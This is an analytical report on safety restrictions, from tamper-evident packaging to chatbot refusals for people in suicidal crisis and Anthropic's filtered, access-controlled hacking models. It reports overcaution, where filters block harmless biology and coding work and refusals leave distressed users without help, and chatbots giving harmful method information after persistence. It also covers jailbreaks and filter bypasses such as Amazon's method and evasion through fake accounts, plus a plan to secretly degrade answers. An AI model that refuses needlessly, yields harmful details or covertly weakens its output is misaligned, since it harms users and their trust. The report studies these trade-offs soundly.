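Tampering killed seven people in 1982, before the rule, and five in the two later years that had fatal incidents. This comparison is almost no evidence about whether the packaging worked. The government acted because 1982 had been exceptionally bad, so later years would probably have had fewer deaths whatever it did. Counting incidents instead of deaths makes the rule look worse, since one fatal incident prompted it and three followed.

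The years after 1991 look more encouraging, as the FDA's 1998 account lists no later deaths. Three fatal incidents had followed the Chicago murders in a little over eight years. At that rate, the chance of none in the next seven and three-quarter years would have been about 6%, so the risk may really have fallen. But this calculation treats each crime as independent, and copycats make attacks cluster, which makes long quiet periods more likely. Even if the risk did fall, the cause could have been better seals, the disappearance of most capsules, the criminal penalties or fading public interest in the crime.

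Researchers had no comparison group to help separate these explanations. The rule applied nationwide, so they could not compare states with and without it. They could not use the exempt products instead, because the FDA had exempted most of them partly because it judged that tampering with them was less likely. A trial could not have answered the question either. Fatal incidents happened once every few years in a country of more than 200 million people, so researchers would have needed to follow an enormous population for decades.

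The FDA said in 1998 that it was "impossible to predict precisely" how many lives its latest changes would save. It expected them to cost manufacturers a one-time $15.5 million, including $10 million for new labels. If the changes prevented three deaths, that would be about $5 million per death. No study could show that sealing the remaining capsules saved lives, so the argument for it was that it was cheap and would plausibly make tampering easier to see.

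## Chatbot refusals to people in distress and to minors

A tamper-evident seal is the same for every buyer, but a chatbot has to judge each user from what they type. If it misjudges someone, it may give dangerous information to a person in crisis or turn away a person who only wanted to talk. Chatbots now nearly always suggest outside help when a user first mentions suicidal thoughts, but their next responses vary widely. No published study appears to link chatbot refusals to fewer injuries or deaths.

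### How a chatbot decides what to refuse

Whether a model refuses depends on how the conversation is worded. The company running the model can filter the conversation or pass it to a different model. In its September 2025 plan, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI promised to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

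Two very different messages can use the same words. A chatbot can decline a request for information that would help someone hurt themselves, but a person who writes that they feel suicidal has not asked for anything harmful. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk and Refusal* that refusing to engage with that person can itself be a safety failure.

Instead of flatly refusing, a chatbot can give a crisis line number, or reply supportively and ask whether the person is safe. It can also give a safe partial answer. For example, it can warn that two medicines are dangerous together and urge the person to call a poison centre, without discussing amounts.

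### Answers to questions at different levels of risk

Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues published a study in *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025 that tested chatbots on questions about suicide. Clinicians sorted 30 questions into five levels of risk. The researchers put each question 100 times to each of ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, for a total of 9,000 replies.

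The chatbots did well at the extremes, according to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026), a review of 11 studies. All three declined the very-high-risk questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. But the chatbots did not reliably distinguish the levels in between, and were too permissive with some questions and too cautious with others. ChatGPT gave direct answers to high-risk questions 78% of the time, 404 Media reports, while in the same test the chatbots often hesitated over questions from people looking for therapeutic help.

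The companies had also set different thresholds for answering. Claude's odds of answering directly were twice ChatGPT's, and Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's. The study can't show which threshold was safest, because a direct answer may be harmless and a refusal may leave a frightened person without help. Petrova (2025) notes that the study also tested single questions rather than conversations and relied on a small panel of experts. The tests were run in October 2024 on models that the companies have since replaced.

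Northeastern University's *New Northeastern research raises concerns over AI’s handling of suicide-related questions* reports on a test of whether leading chatbots would keep refusing. They refused at first, but most gave detailed harmful information later in the same conversation, and only one resisted every attempt.

The researchers accept that people can find such information elsewhere, but one of the two, Cansu Canca, argues that "there is merit in delaying the information", because self-harm can be impulsive. Her argument fits the evidence from paracetamol overdoses that many crises are short. However, it supports refusals that last as long as the crisis, and the chatbots in these tests stopped refusing much sooner.

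### How protection weakens over a long conversation

A chatbot's safeguards can weaken over a long conversation, much as a child-resistant bottle cap can wear out with use. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly point to a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but after many messages might give an answer that broke its rules.

Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, ran conversations of up to 20 turns between three chatbots and 50 simulated patients. The chatbots often overstepped, on average after about nine turns under one kind of pressure and fewer than five under another. Usually they did so by promising that everything would be fine. A frightened person can hear that as a medical opinion, but a filter that looks for dangerous instructions would miss it.

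*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes a larger audit of nine chatbots, using 810 simulated conversations and 30 types of user. Concerning behaviour built up over the conversation, though newer models showed less of it. The risk was highest when ordinary supportive replies reinforced the user's particular vulnerability, so a warm reply that helps one person may harm another.

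Newer models did not do better on every measure. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in September 2026, with 150 scripted conversations each. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject. Every chatbot recommended outside help, and in 99.7% of conversations the recommendation came in the first reply. California has required roughly this of companion chatbots since January 2026, but the law does not specify what should happen if the person says no.

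After the user first declined, the chatbots behaved very differently. The table shows four of them.

| Chatbot | Replies urging outside help | Replies asking about safety | Replies offering to keep talking | Conversations that returned to outside help after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6% | 97.0% | 97.7% | 82.7% |
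| ChatGPT default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 100% | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.0% |

*The first three columns cover replies after the user had declined help and before the change of subject.*

Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 always asked about safety but almost never mentioned outside help again until the subject changed. Neither approach is obviously right. Suicide-prevention training teaches laypeople to find out what is stopping a person from getting help, but only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked about this.

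In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one was quicker to stop suggesting outside help. The difference was small for the Claude and Gemini models, but OpenAI's two newer models persisted only about half as long as their predecessors. Chatbots that stopped sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could make a lonely person less likely to turn to anyone else.

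These results may not match what people see in an app, because the researchers tested the models without the instructions and safety layers that a company adds. Their simulated users also declined help in the same words every time. Nobody has tested whether a more persistent chatbot leads more people to seek help.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* describes work with more than 170 mental-health experts that cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. In May 2026 OpenAI added short safety summaries, which give the model context about risks that become clear only over time, and reported a 39% improvement in safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases. Both figures measure how well replies met OpenAI's own standard, so they are weak evidence about what happened to users.

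### When a refusal feels like abandonment

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked people how refusals felt. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the surveyed users had experienced a refusal.

Participants rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful (midpoint 4). Professionals' ratings averaged 4.07 and users' 3.64, but the survey was so small that this difference could easily be due to chance. Together, the two groups rated the long-term effects (4.07) higher than the short-term ones (3.49). This fits the story of one user, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. He was angry when ChatGPT told him to get help but later decided it had been right.

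Others could not use or did not trust the help the chatbot recommended. One woman avoided crisis lines because she feared they would trace her location or send the police. Another user switched to a different chatbot after a refusal, an example of substitution. A professional warned that someone given only a crisis number might feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". Most of the professionals still favoured referring people to human help because they thought a chatbot's own advice in a crisis was too unpredictable.

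The study was small, and its participants were volunteers. The examples came from news stories and Reddit, where people are more likely to describe bad experiences than good ones. The study therefore shows how refusals can hurt but not how often they do. Participants suggested inexpensive improvements, such as asking what the person means before refusing, blaming the system's limits rather than the user, and offering a choice of services.

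Making chatbots refuse less often would not be enough to solve the problem. Goel and colleagues gave eight models about 3,200 social-media posts that disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and used another AI model to judge the replies. Most of the models rarely refused, but many of their replies had other faults, such as overlooking the person's distress or giving inaccurate information.

In one part of the experiment, Goel and colleagues told the models which signs of suicidal thinking each post contained. The refusal rate of one model, Llama 3.1, then fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of its replies with at least one fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Instructions written with clinicians worked much better, significantly reducing faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons and also reducing refusals in the models that had refused most. The same team helped write the instructions and the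 scoring rules, so the scores may partly reflect how closely the models followed instructions. Still, this is good evidence that a chatbot can refuse less without becoming more dangerous if it is told what to do instead.

Caution can also interfere with treatment. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues tested four models on 250 scenarios from a therapy in which people with post-traumatic stress deliberately revisit a painful memory. The models tended to calm the patient or insert crisis hotline numbers, which interrupts the exercise. In the most severe scenarios, three of the four scored 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness, although nearly all their replies acknowledged the patient's feelings.

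The title overstates the result, since no patients took part and AI models did the scoring. An ordinary chatbot can't detect whether a therapist is supervising, so stopping to check on someone in severe distress is a sensible default. The finding matters more for products sold as therapy.

### Lawsuits over users' deaths

Permissive answers have led to lawsuits. On the day McBain's study appeared, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT was responsible. In an earlier case, a family sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, after a 14-year-old's suicide. The court declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage and let a product-liability claim go ahead, according to *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, an article from the Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard's health-law centre. In May 2026 the parents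 of a 19-year-old student sued OpenAI over his death from a combination of drugs that he had discussed with ChatGPT.

By December 2025, 42 state attorneys general had written to 13 AI companies about at least six deaths. These cases cannot show how often chatbots contribute to a death or prevent one. A court that lets a claim proceed has not found that the chatbot caused the death.

In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Miers and Yeh fear that such lawsuits will make companies cut people off or push a crisis number at the first sign of sadness. They point out that nearly half of Americans with a known mental-health condition never seek treatment. In a survey of about 1,000 users of the chatbot Replika, 30 said it had helped them avoid suicide. This result is encouraging but self-reported, and the survey could not include anyone who had died. Miers and Yeh want lawmakers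 to consider shielding companies from liability so that companies keep improving this kind of support.

The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, interviewed by Frances in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025), takes a stricter view. She says chatbots must withhold information about methods every time and guide people towards human help, and that they should do more of this as distress increases. But she also wants them to offer a sense of connection and simple coping skills. The two sides are close, because a chatbot can withhold dangerous details and keep talking. They differ mainly on whether the threat of lawsuits makes companies build that kind of chatbot or one that refuses more bluntly.

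### Drug questions and the duties of pharmacists

Refusing to answer a question about drugs can be dangerous if the person has already taken something and needs a warning. Harm reduction is a public-health approach that aims to make drug use less dangerous without insisting that people stop first. American case law on pharmacists offers a model for applying harm reduction to chatbots, because courts expect pharmacists to do more than hand over a product or refuse to.

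- In 1994 Indiana's highest court held that a pharmacist must stop refilling a dangerous prescription if the customer is using it up unreasonably fast.
- In 2002 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy with a customer's allergy on file had to warn her or her doctor about a drug that was unsafe for her.
- In the same year the highest court in Massachusetts held that a pharmacy that chose to give information about a drug's side effects had to give it completely.

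By analogy with pharmacists' duties, a chatbot should use what the person has already told it, detect worrying patterns, and give complete warnings. In the 2026 case, ChatGPT reportedly warned the student that the combination was dangerous but then suggested an amount. A chatbot that followed these duties would have refused to suggest an amount, explained the danger, and directed him to urgent help.

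The analogy is useful but has limits. A pharmacist is trained and licensed, has a record of the person's prescriptions, and can phone the doctor. A chatbot usually has only the user's account, which may be wrong or incomplete. The court cases also concerned medicines, not illegal drugs. For illegal drugs, the Petrie-Flom Center uses doctors as its model, who may not prescribe most of them but can advise patients on reducing the risks. It proposes that chatbots answer safety questions, decline to help people make or obtain drugs, and refer users to addiction specialists.

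Supporters of harm reduction argue that a blanket refusal sends people to internet forums or friends who know less. This worry is reasonable, because the switch from OxyContin to heroin shows that a worse substitute can cancel a safeguard's benefit. Needle exchanges and similar programmes have a good record of reducing harm without increasing drug use. But they provide equipment and contact with trained staff, so their success is only indirect evidence for advice from a chatbot.

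No published study has measured how often leading chatbots refuse drug questions, where people go after a refusal, or whether a careful answer would have helped them more. Research on suicidal users has a similar gap, because it mostly scores replies to simulated users instead of following real people. Existing studies therefore can't show whether stricter refusals would reduce or increase deaths.

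### Age checks and parental controls

Some companies have restricted the product itself for minors. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025. For that age group this was closer to a ban than to friction, because it applied whether or not the chatbot detected a crisis, though the company still had to know which users were under 18.

A company can ask users their age, estimate it from how they use the service, or check a document or a photograph of their face. Asking relies on honesty, and checking requires people to hand over sensitive information. Estimates mistake some minors for adults and some adults for minors. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and a system correctly identifies 90% of them but also mistakes 5% of adults for minors. Ten minors would keep full access, and 45 adults would lose it. Those adults would be a third of the people restricted,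 and some of them might have been using the chatbot for support.

Parental controls have a different weakness. They protect only children whose parents switch them on, just as a safety cap works only if somebody closes it. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT in its September 2025 plan, a week after the teenager's parents sued. The controls may miss teenagers whose parents do not know they use a chatbot, or teenagers who hide it because they are not ready to talk to their family. Whiteside's coalition of suicide-prevention experts welcomed parental controls and age prediction but called them far from enough.

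Closing a service to minors can also have drawbacks. In a survey of people aged 12 to 21 that Miers and Yeh cite, 13% had used chatbots for mental-health advice, and more than 92% of those said it had helped. This does not show that the advice made them safer, but some may have had nobody else to ask. Others, if shut out, may move to a service with weaker protections, so a fall in the number of minors on Character.AI would not show that fewer were coming to harm. To find that out, researchers would have to follow young people across all the services they use, and keep following those who stop using chatbots.

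## Restricted access to AI models with hacking and biology skills

AI companies have begun to check who is using models that can break into computers or help with dangerous biology, whereas chatbots that talk to people in distress usually know only what those people type. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, gave its best hacking model only to chosen organisations in April 2026. Two months later it sold a version to everyone, with filters that passed risky requests to a weaker model but also caught many harmless ones. These restrictions gave defenders extra time to repair their software, but probably months rather than years, because rival companies and open-weight models are catching up.

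### Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

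Anthropic decided not to sell the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. In early June, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

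The model could also write attacks that used many of the flaws it found. Defenders mainly need to find flaws so they can repair them, while attackers need to find flaws and write attacks that use them. The case for restricting attack writing is therefore stronger than the case for restricting the search for flaws.

In *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier is sceptical of Anthropic's claims. He calls the April announcement self-serving and notes that a British group found OpenAI's latest public model just as powerful.

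Some critics also thought the project favoured large organisations. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic in May that contracts should not stop any participant from warning others about urgent risks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic loosened its rules so that participants could share important findings outside the project.

### How Fable 5 passed requests to a weaker model

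When Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June, it said that it did not have safeguards good enough to release such a model to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did. A week later, it judged its safeguards ready and put Claude Fable 5 on general sale. Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for the Glasswing partners, except that Mythos 5 runs without the hacking filters.

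Anthropic describes how requests to Fable 5 were to be handled, which works in four steps.

1. Filters called classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model.
2. If they find nothing risky, Fable 5 answers.
3. If they do, they stop Fable 5. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice.
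4. Anthropic keeps the conversation for 30 days, so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests.

A false alarm inconveniences the user less under this system than a plain refusal would, because Opus 4.8 is a capable model. But an attacker can still get any help that Opus 4.8 will give, so at best the filters withhold only the extra help that Fable 5 could have given.

Anthropic sorts hacking requests into four groups.

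| Group | Examples | What the filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow, with some false alarms |

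The false alarms are partly deliberate, because Anthropic sets the filters to catch some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knowingly launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It did so because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for all customers, including the many who never ask about biology.

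### Who bore the cost

Anthropic said that the filters activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. They affected a few subjects more heavily than that average suggests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collects results from independent testers.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index of economically useful tasks | Opus 4.8 stepped in on about 8% of tasks |
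| Vals AI's biology and security questions | Fable 5 refused nearly 100% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 93.18% correct with Opus 4.8's help, 55.56% with refusals counted as failures |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks | Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks |

The science result implies that Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers. People using Anthropic's own apps might hardly have noticed the switch, since it was automatic there. Developers who connected their software directly to Fable 5 got a refusal unless they had turned on the fallback.

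The filters caught harmless requests from ordinary users. A journalist who asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its launch got the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The question worked normally by the time the article came out. Minton (2026), in *There be Dragons*, describes losing Fable 5 halfway through work on a fantasy story. He had suggested basing the dragons on real predators, and the model's searches on that subject seem to have set off the biology filter.

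Later models had similar trouble. The technology writer Mike Loukides had used Claude for months to produce a daily digest of technology news until the filter on Claude Sonnet 5 blocked it, apparently because his instructions described one news site as covering vulnerabilities and exploits. He changed the wording, but the original conversation stayed blocked and he had to start a new one. A similar digest ran without problems on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so overcautious filters can push harmless customers, as well as attackers, to a competitor.

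The filters also hindered defenders. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 passed his routine work of investigating break-ins and detecting attacks to Opus 4.8. The filters are supposed to help with such tasks, or at least leave them alone. These are individual reports, so they show what kinds of mistake the filters made but not how often.

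Anthropic had planned to secretly make Fable 5's answers worse when a request seemed aimed at building a leading language model. AI researchers who weren't told about this might build on a degraded answer instead of using another model. After an outcry, Anthropic agreed within two days to show users when it happened. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026).

The 30-day storage rule also made the model harder to check. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the test's secret questions.

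### What changed in later versions

In August Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology filter, asked experts for comments, and retrained the filter. Switches to a weaker model on biology questions fell by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, but questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists gained little.

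On its own, the 85% figure is weak evidence that the filter improved, because turning the filter off would have cut switches by 100%. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful requests, but to judge the trade-off, outsiders would also need to know how many dangerous requests each version misses.

The next model, Fable 5.1, brought a similar improvement for security work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interruptions per session among users of the company's coding tool. Part of this drop came from a rule change that lets the model search for flaws in software but not write exploits for them.

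The weaker models, meanwhile, were becoming stronger. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from The Batch, reports that Claude Opus 5 has its own hacking filter, which sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 67.6% on a hacking test, above the 61.7% of the restricted Mythos 5.1. A company that relies on a weaker model as the safe alternative must therefore keep an old one in service or restrict the newer ones too.

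### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the method made the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected at the time that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness.

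Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series of open-weight models. Every model it tried could write the demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order kept nobody from the abilities that had prompted it, because other models had them too, and substitution, in the sense used for bottle caps, was close to 100%.

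The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Customers around the world had been without it in the meantime. The restored version included another filter trained by Anthropic, which blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding more often.

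In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its models and faster reports of serious weaknesses. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check the nationality of AI users. Such checks could make a future order less disruptive for Americans but would make it easier to exclude foreign defenders. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to organisations in the United States.

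### How long the head start lasts

The best argument for broad blocking is that it gives defenders time. Unlike a suicidal crisis, a criminal's motive usually lasts, so delaying an attack on software helps only if someone fixes the software in the meantime.

Anthropic says that models now find flaws faster than people can confirm, report and fix them. CyberScoop reports that the company's product Claude Security helped to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It also cites a warning from three security organisations that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. Restricting access for a few months could give the makers of the most important software time to fix its worst flaws, but that is probably not long enough for every hospital and small business to install the fixes.

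Anthropic expected the advantage to be short. In June it predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. That would give the Glasswing partners a lead of roughly eight to 14 months, counting from April. Schneier assumed that other leading models were no more than a few months behind, which suggests a shorter lead.

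By November at least one rival seemed close to Mythos 5.1. In Anthropic's comparison of hacking scores, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%, almost the same as Mythos 5.1, but each company used its own set of tasks, so the two scores are only roughly comparable.

Open-weight models matter more as substitutes, because filters, identity checks, 30-day records and account bans all depend on requests passing through the company's computers. Schneier estimated that open models were less than a year behind the leading models. The 2026 Singapore Consensus put the gap at several months. Neither estimate is specific to hacking, where the gap could be wider or narrower.

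Schneier explains that a harness, the ordinary software that steers a model and gives it tools, can make up for much of a weaker model's disadvantage. A company in Prague used a smaller, cheaper model with a more sophisticated harness to reproduce the few hacking feats of Mythos that outsiders could check. In his view, Fable 5 made similar results possible for people with little expertise. Restricting Fable 5 may therefore hinder amateurs for longer than it hinders skilled attackers.

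Filters prevent fewer attacks when attackers can find an equally good model elsewhere. As a hypothetical example, suppose every attacker meets the filters, which stop 90% of them. If 10% of those stopped can find such a model, the filters prevent 81% of the attacks. If 80% can, the filters prevent only 18%, although they still block 90% of attackers from using the filtered model. The filters burden harmless users equally in both cases.

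This is why Anthropic also tries to slow down the copying of its models. It says some developers use thousands of fake accounts to collect Claude's answers and train competing models on them. Fable 5.1 blocked one common method. If the filters against copying work, all the other restrictions will stay useful for longer.

Schneier accepts that delay has some value but doubts that governments will use it well, because the problem needs international action and no institution can organise it. His doubt is harder to answer for biology than for software, because human bodies can't be patched. Delay helps only if governments use the time to work on other defences, such as vaccines. The case for blocking biology questions depends more on how much harm a single successful attack could do.

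### Access for verified users

The filters block some legitimate security work only because they can't identify the user. Companies pay testers to break into their own networks, and a tester's request can look exactly like an attacker's. If the AI company knows who the tester is, it can relax the filters for that person and keep them for everyone else.

OpenAI has a trusted-access programme of this kind for security work. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that such programmes give AI companies a new kind of power, because the companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm that fails to qualify may be at a disadvantage even if its staff are highly skilled.

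Anthropic at first offered security professionals a single level of relaxed filters on its less powerful models. In October it introduced three levels and added Mythos models, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Business customers can apply for any level. Anthropic invites individuals, such as independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software, to apply for the Defense Access level. The Glasswing partners moved to the Specialized Access level.

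A separate programme relaxes the biology filters for life scientists and leaves the other filters in place. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by the time Mythos 5.1 was released. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also describes building Mythos into existing security tools, which could help a small hospital that would never apply for access itself.

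Companies that check users at the start still need to monitor what they do. In 2025, Anthropic was already removing users who repeatedly tried to get around Claude's safeguards, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. It later cut off researchers it suspected of working on biological weapons. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that one researcher hid their location behind computers in the United States and used an automatically generated account. The researchers also disguised the purpose of their requests. The case shows that monitoring can catch people a filter misses, but a banned user can open another account or download a model.

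Businesses may object to monitoring because they don't want an AI company to keep their confidential work. Anthropic addresses this with a system that stores the records on the customer's own computers and checks them automatically. By default, the customer does any human review. This protects privacy, but it would be a weak safeguard if the customer's own managers were misusing the model.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes a finer system that matches users to categories of request.

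1. With help from experts, the company sorts sensitive knowledge into categories by risk.
2. It chooses a check for each category. In biology, basic facts might need none, some laboratory protocols an identity check, and the riskiest topics a biosafety certificate.
3. When the model starts to produce an answer in a restricted category, the system looks up whether the user has passed the check.
4. If not, it refuses and explains which check would unlock the answer. In doubtful cases it can allow the answer but keep a closer record.

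If a company requires checks only for requests it would otherwise refuse, honest users gain an option. Checks could also hinder people who break a dangerous question into innocent-looking pieces, but the company would have to restrict the pieces too, which would inconvenience people who can now ask freely. Wybitul estimates that requiring a check for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of requests, and that an identity check would cost less than $2 per user. Like Anthropic's 5% of sessions, the 0.85% is an average, and the checks would fall mostly on biologists.

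The title is an overstatement. Nobody had tested whether a filter could reliably sort answers into such categories, and a certificate shows that someone has been trained but not what they intend to do. Linking real names to sensitive questions also creates a record that a government or thief might want. Researchers in some countries could not obtain the right certificates. Wybitul suggests that companies approve these researchers by hand, but company staff would then have to judge strangers, as Sri Lanka's pesticide sellers do.

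## How the strength of AI misuse safeguards is measured

To find out whether their filters and identity checks work before a disaster happens, AI companies pay testers to attack them and record how long the testers take to get through. For some models, this time has risen sharply. But using these times to estimate how much harm the safeguards prevent requires many assumptions, and there is little evidence from real-world use to check the estimates against.

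### The claim a developer has to defend

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes this definition from the UK Ministry of Defence and describes two kinds of argument about AI misuse. A developer can argue that its model is too weak to help an attacker, which is tested in trials with novices. It can also argue that the model could help but safeguards prevent it, which is tested by having professional testers attack the system.

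In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through the second argument for an imaginary developer, which has to show that its AI assistant, with safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. The case covers only novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. Three of the six authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

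Testing works as follows.

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask.
2. Testers try to get the requests answered, in any order they like. They earn bonuses for success and hold no shares in the company, since shareholders might prefer to fail.
3. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards).
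4. The developer plots the number of requests each tester got answered against the time spent. A separate team estimates how much time a banned user would lose, and the developer adds this to the total.

Like the child-panel test for safety caps, this measures the stopping rate but not coverage.

### From testers' hours to expected harm

The developer next has to work out whether that much extra effort would stop real attackers. Clymer and colleagues do this with an "uplift model", which estimates how much the AI adds to attackers' chances of success. The table lists the model's inputs, with invented values.

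| Input | Who supplies it | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Threat experts | 100 |
| Damage per successful attempt | Threat experts | $10 million |
| Time attackers spend before giving up | Threat experts | 1, 2 or 4 months |
| Chance of success without the AI | Threat experts | See next table |
| Chance of success with an unprotected AI | Threat experts, using tests of the model's abilities | See next table |
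| Harmful requests a novice makes per day | Threat experts, using the same tests | 2 |
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Testers | Half a day per request |

The model then calculates:

**added harm per year = attempts × damage per success × (average chance of success with the safeguarded AI − average chance without the AI)**

In this example, a novice with an unprotected AI makes two requests a day, so each takes half a day. Getting past the safeguards adds another half a day, which doubles the time per request. A four-month attempt therefore gets only as far as a two-month attempt with an unprotected AI, and its chance of success falls from 12% to 4%.

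| Time spent | Attempts per year | Success without the AI | Success with an unprotected AI | Success with a safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 months | 30 | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 months | 20 | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.7** | **4.1** | **1.1** |

The safeguarded AI adds 0.4 successes a year, or $4 million of damage. Without safeguards, it would add 3.4 successes, or $34 million. If the developer's limit is $5 million, it can release the model only with safeguards.

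That conclusion is fragile. If 20 of the attackers whom the experts expected to quit after one month carried on for four, the added damage would double to $8 million, which is over the limit, even though the safeguards and the testers' results would be unchanged. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and advise caution when the answer depends heavily on its details. They also assume a fixed number of attempts per year, which leaves out anyone who tries only because the AI makes success look possible.

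After release, the developer keeps testing and has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of all the safeguards, the risk took three months to cross the limit. A month is therefore fast enough, but only because they assumed that a novice needs a long time to carry out an attack. They accept that their approach is hard to justify where someone could cause serious harm with a few requests or in a few days.

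### Testers' times and costs

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the second's, about 40 times as long.

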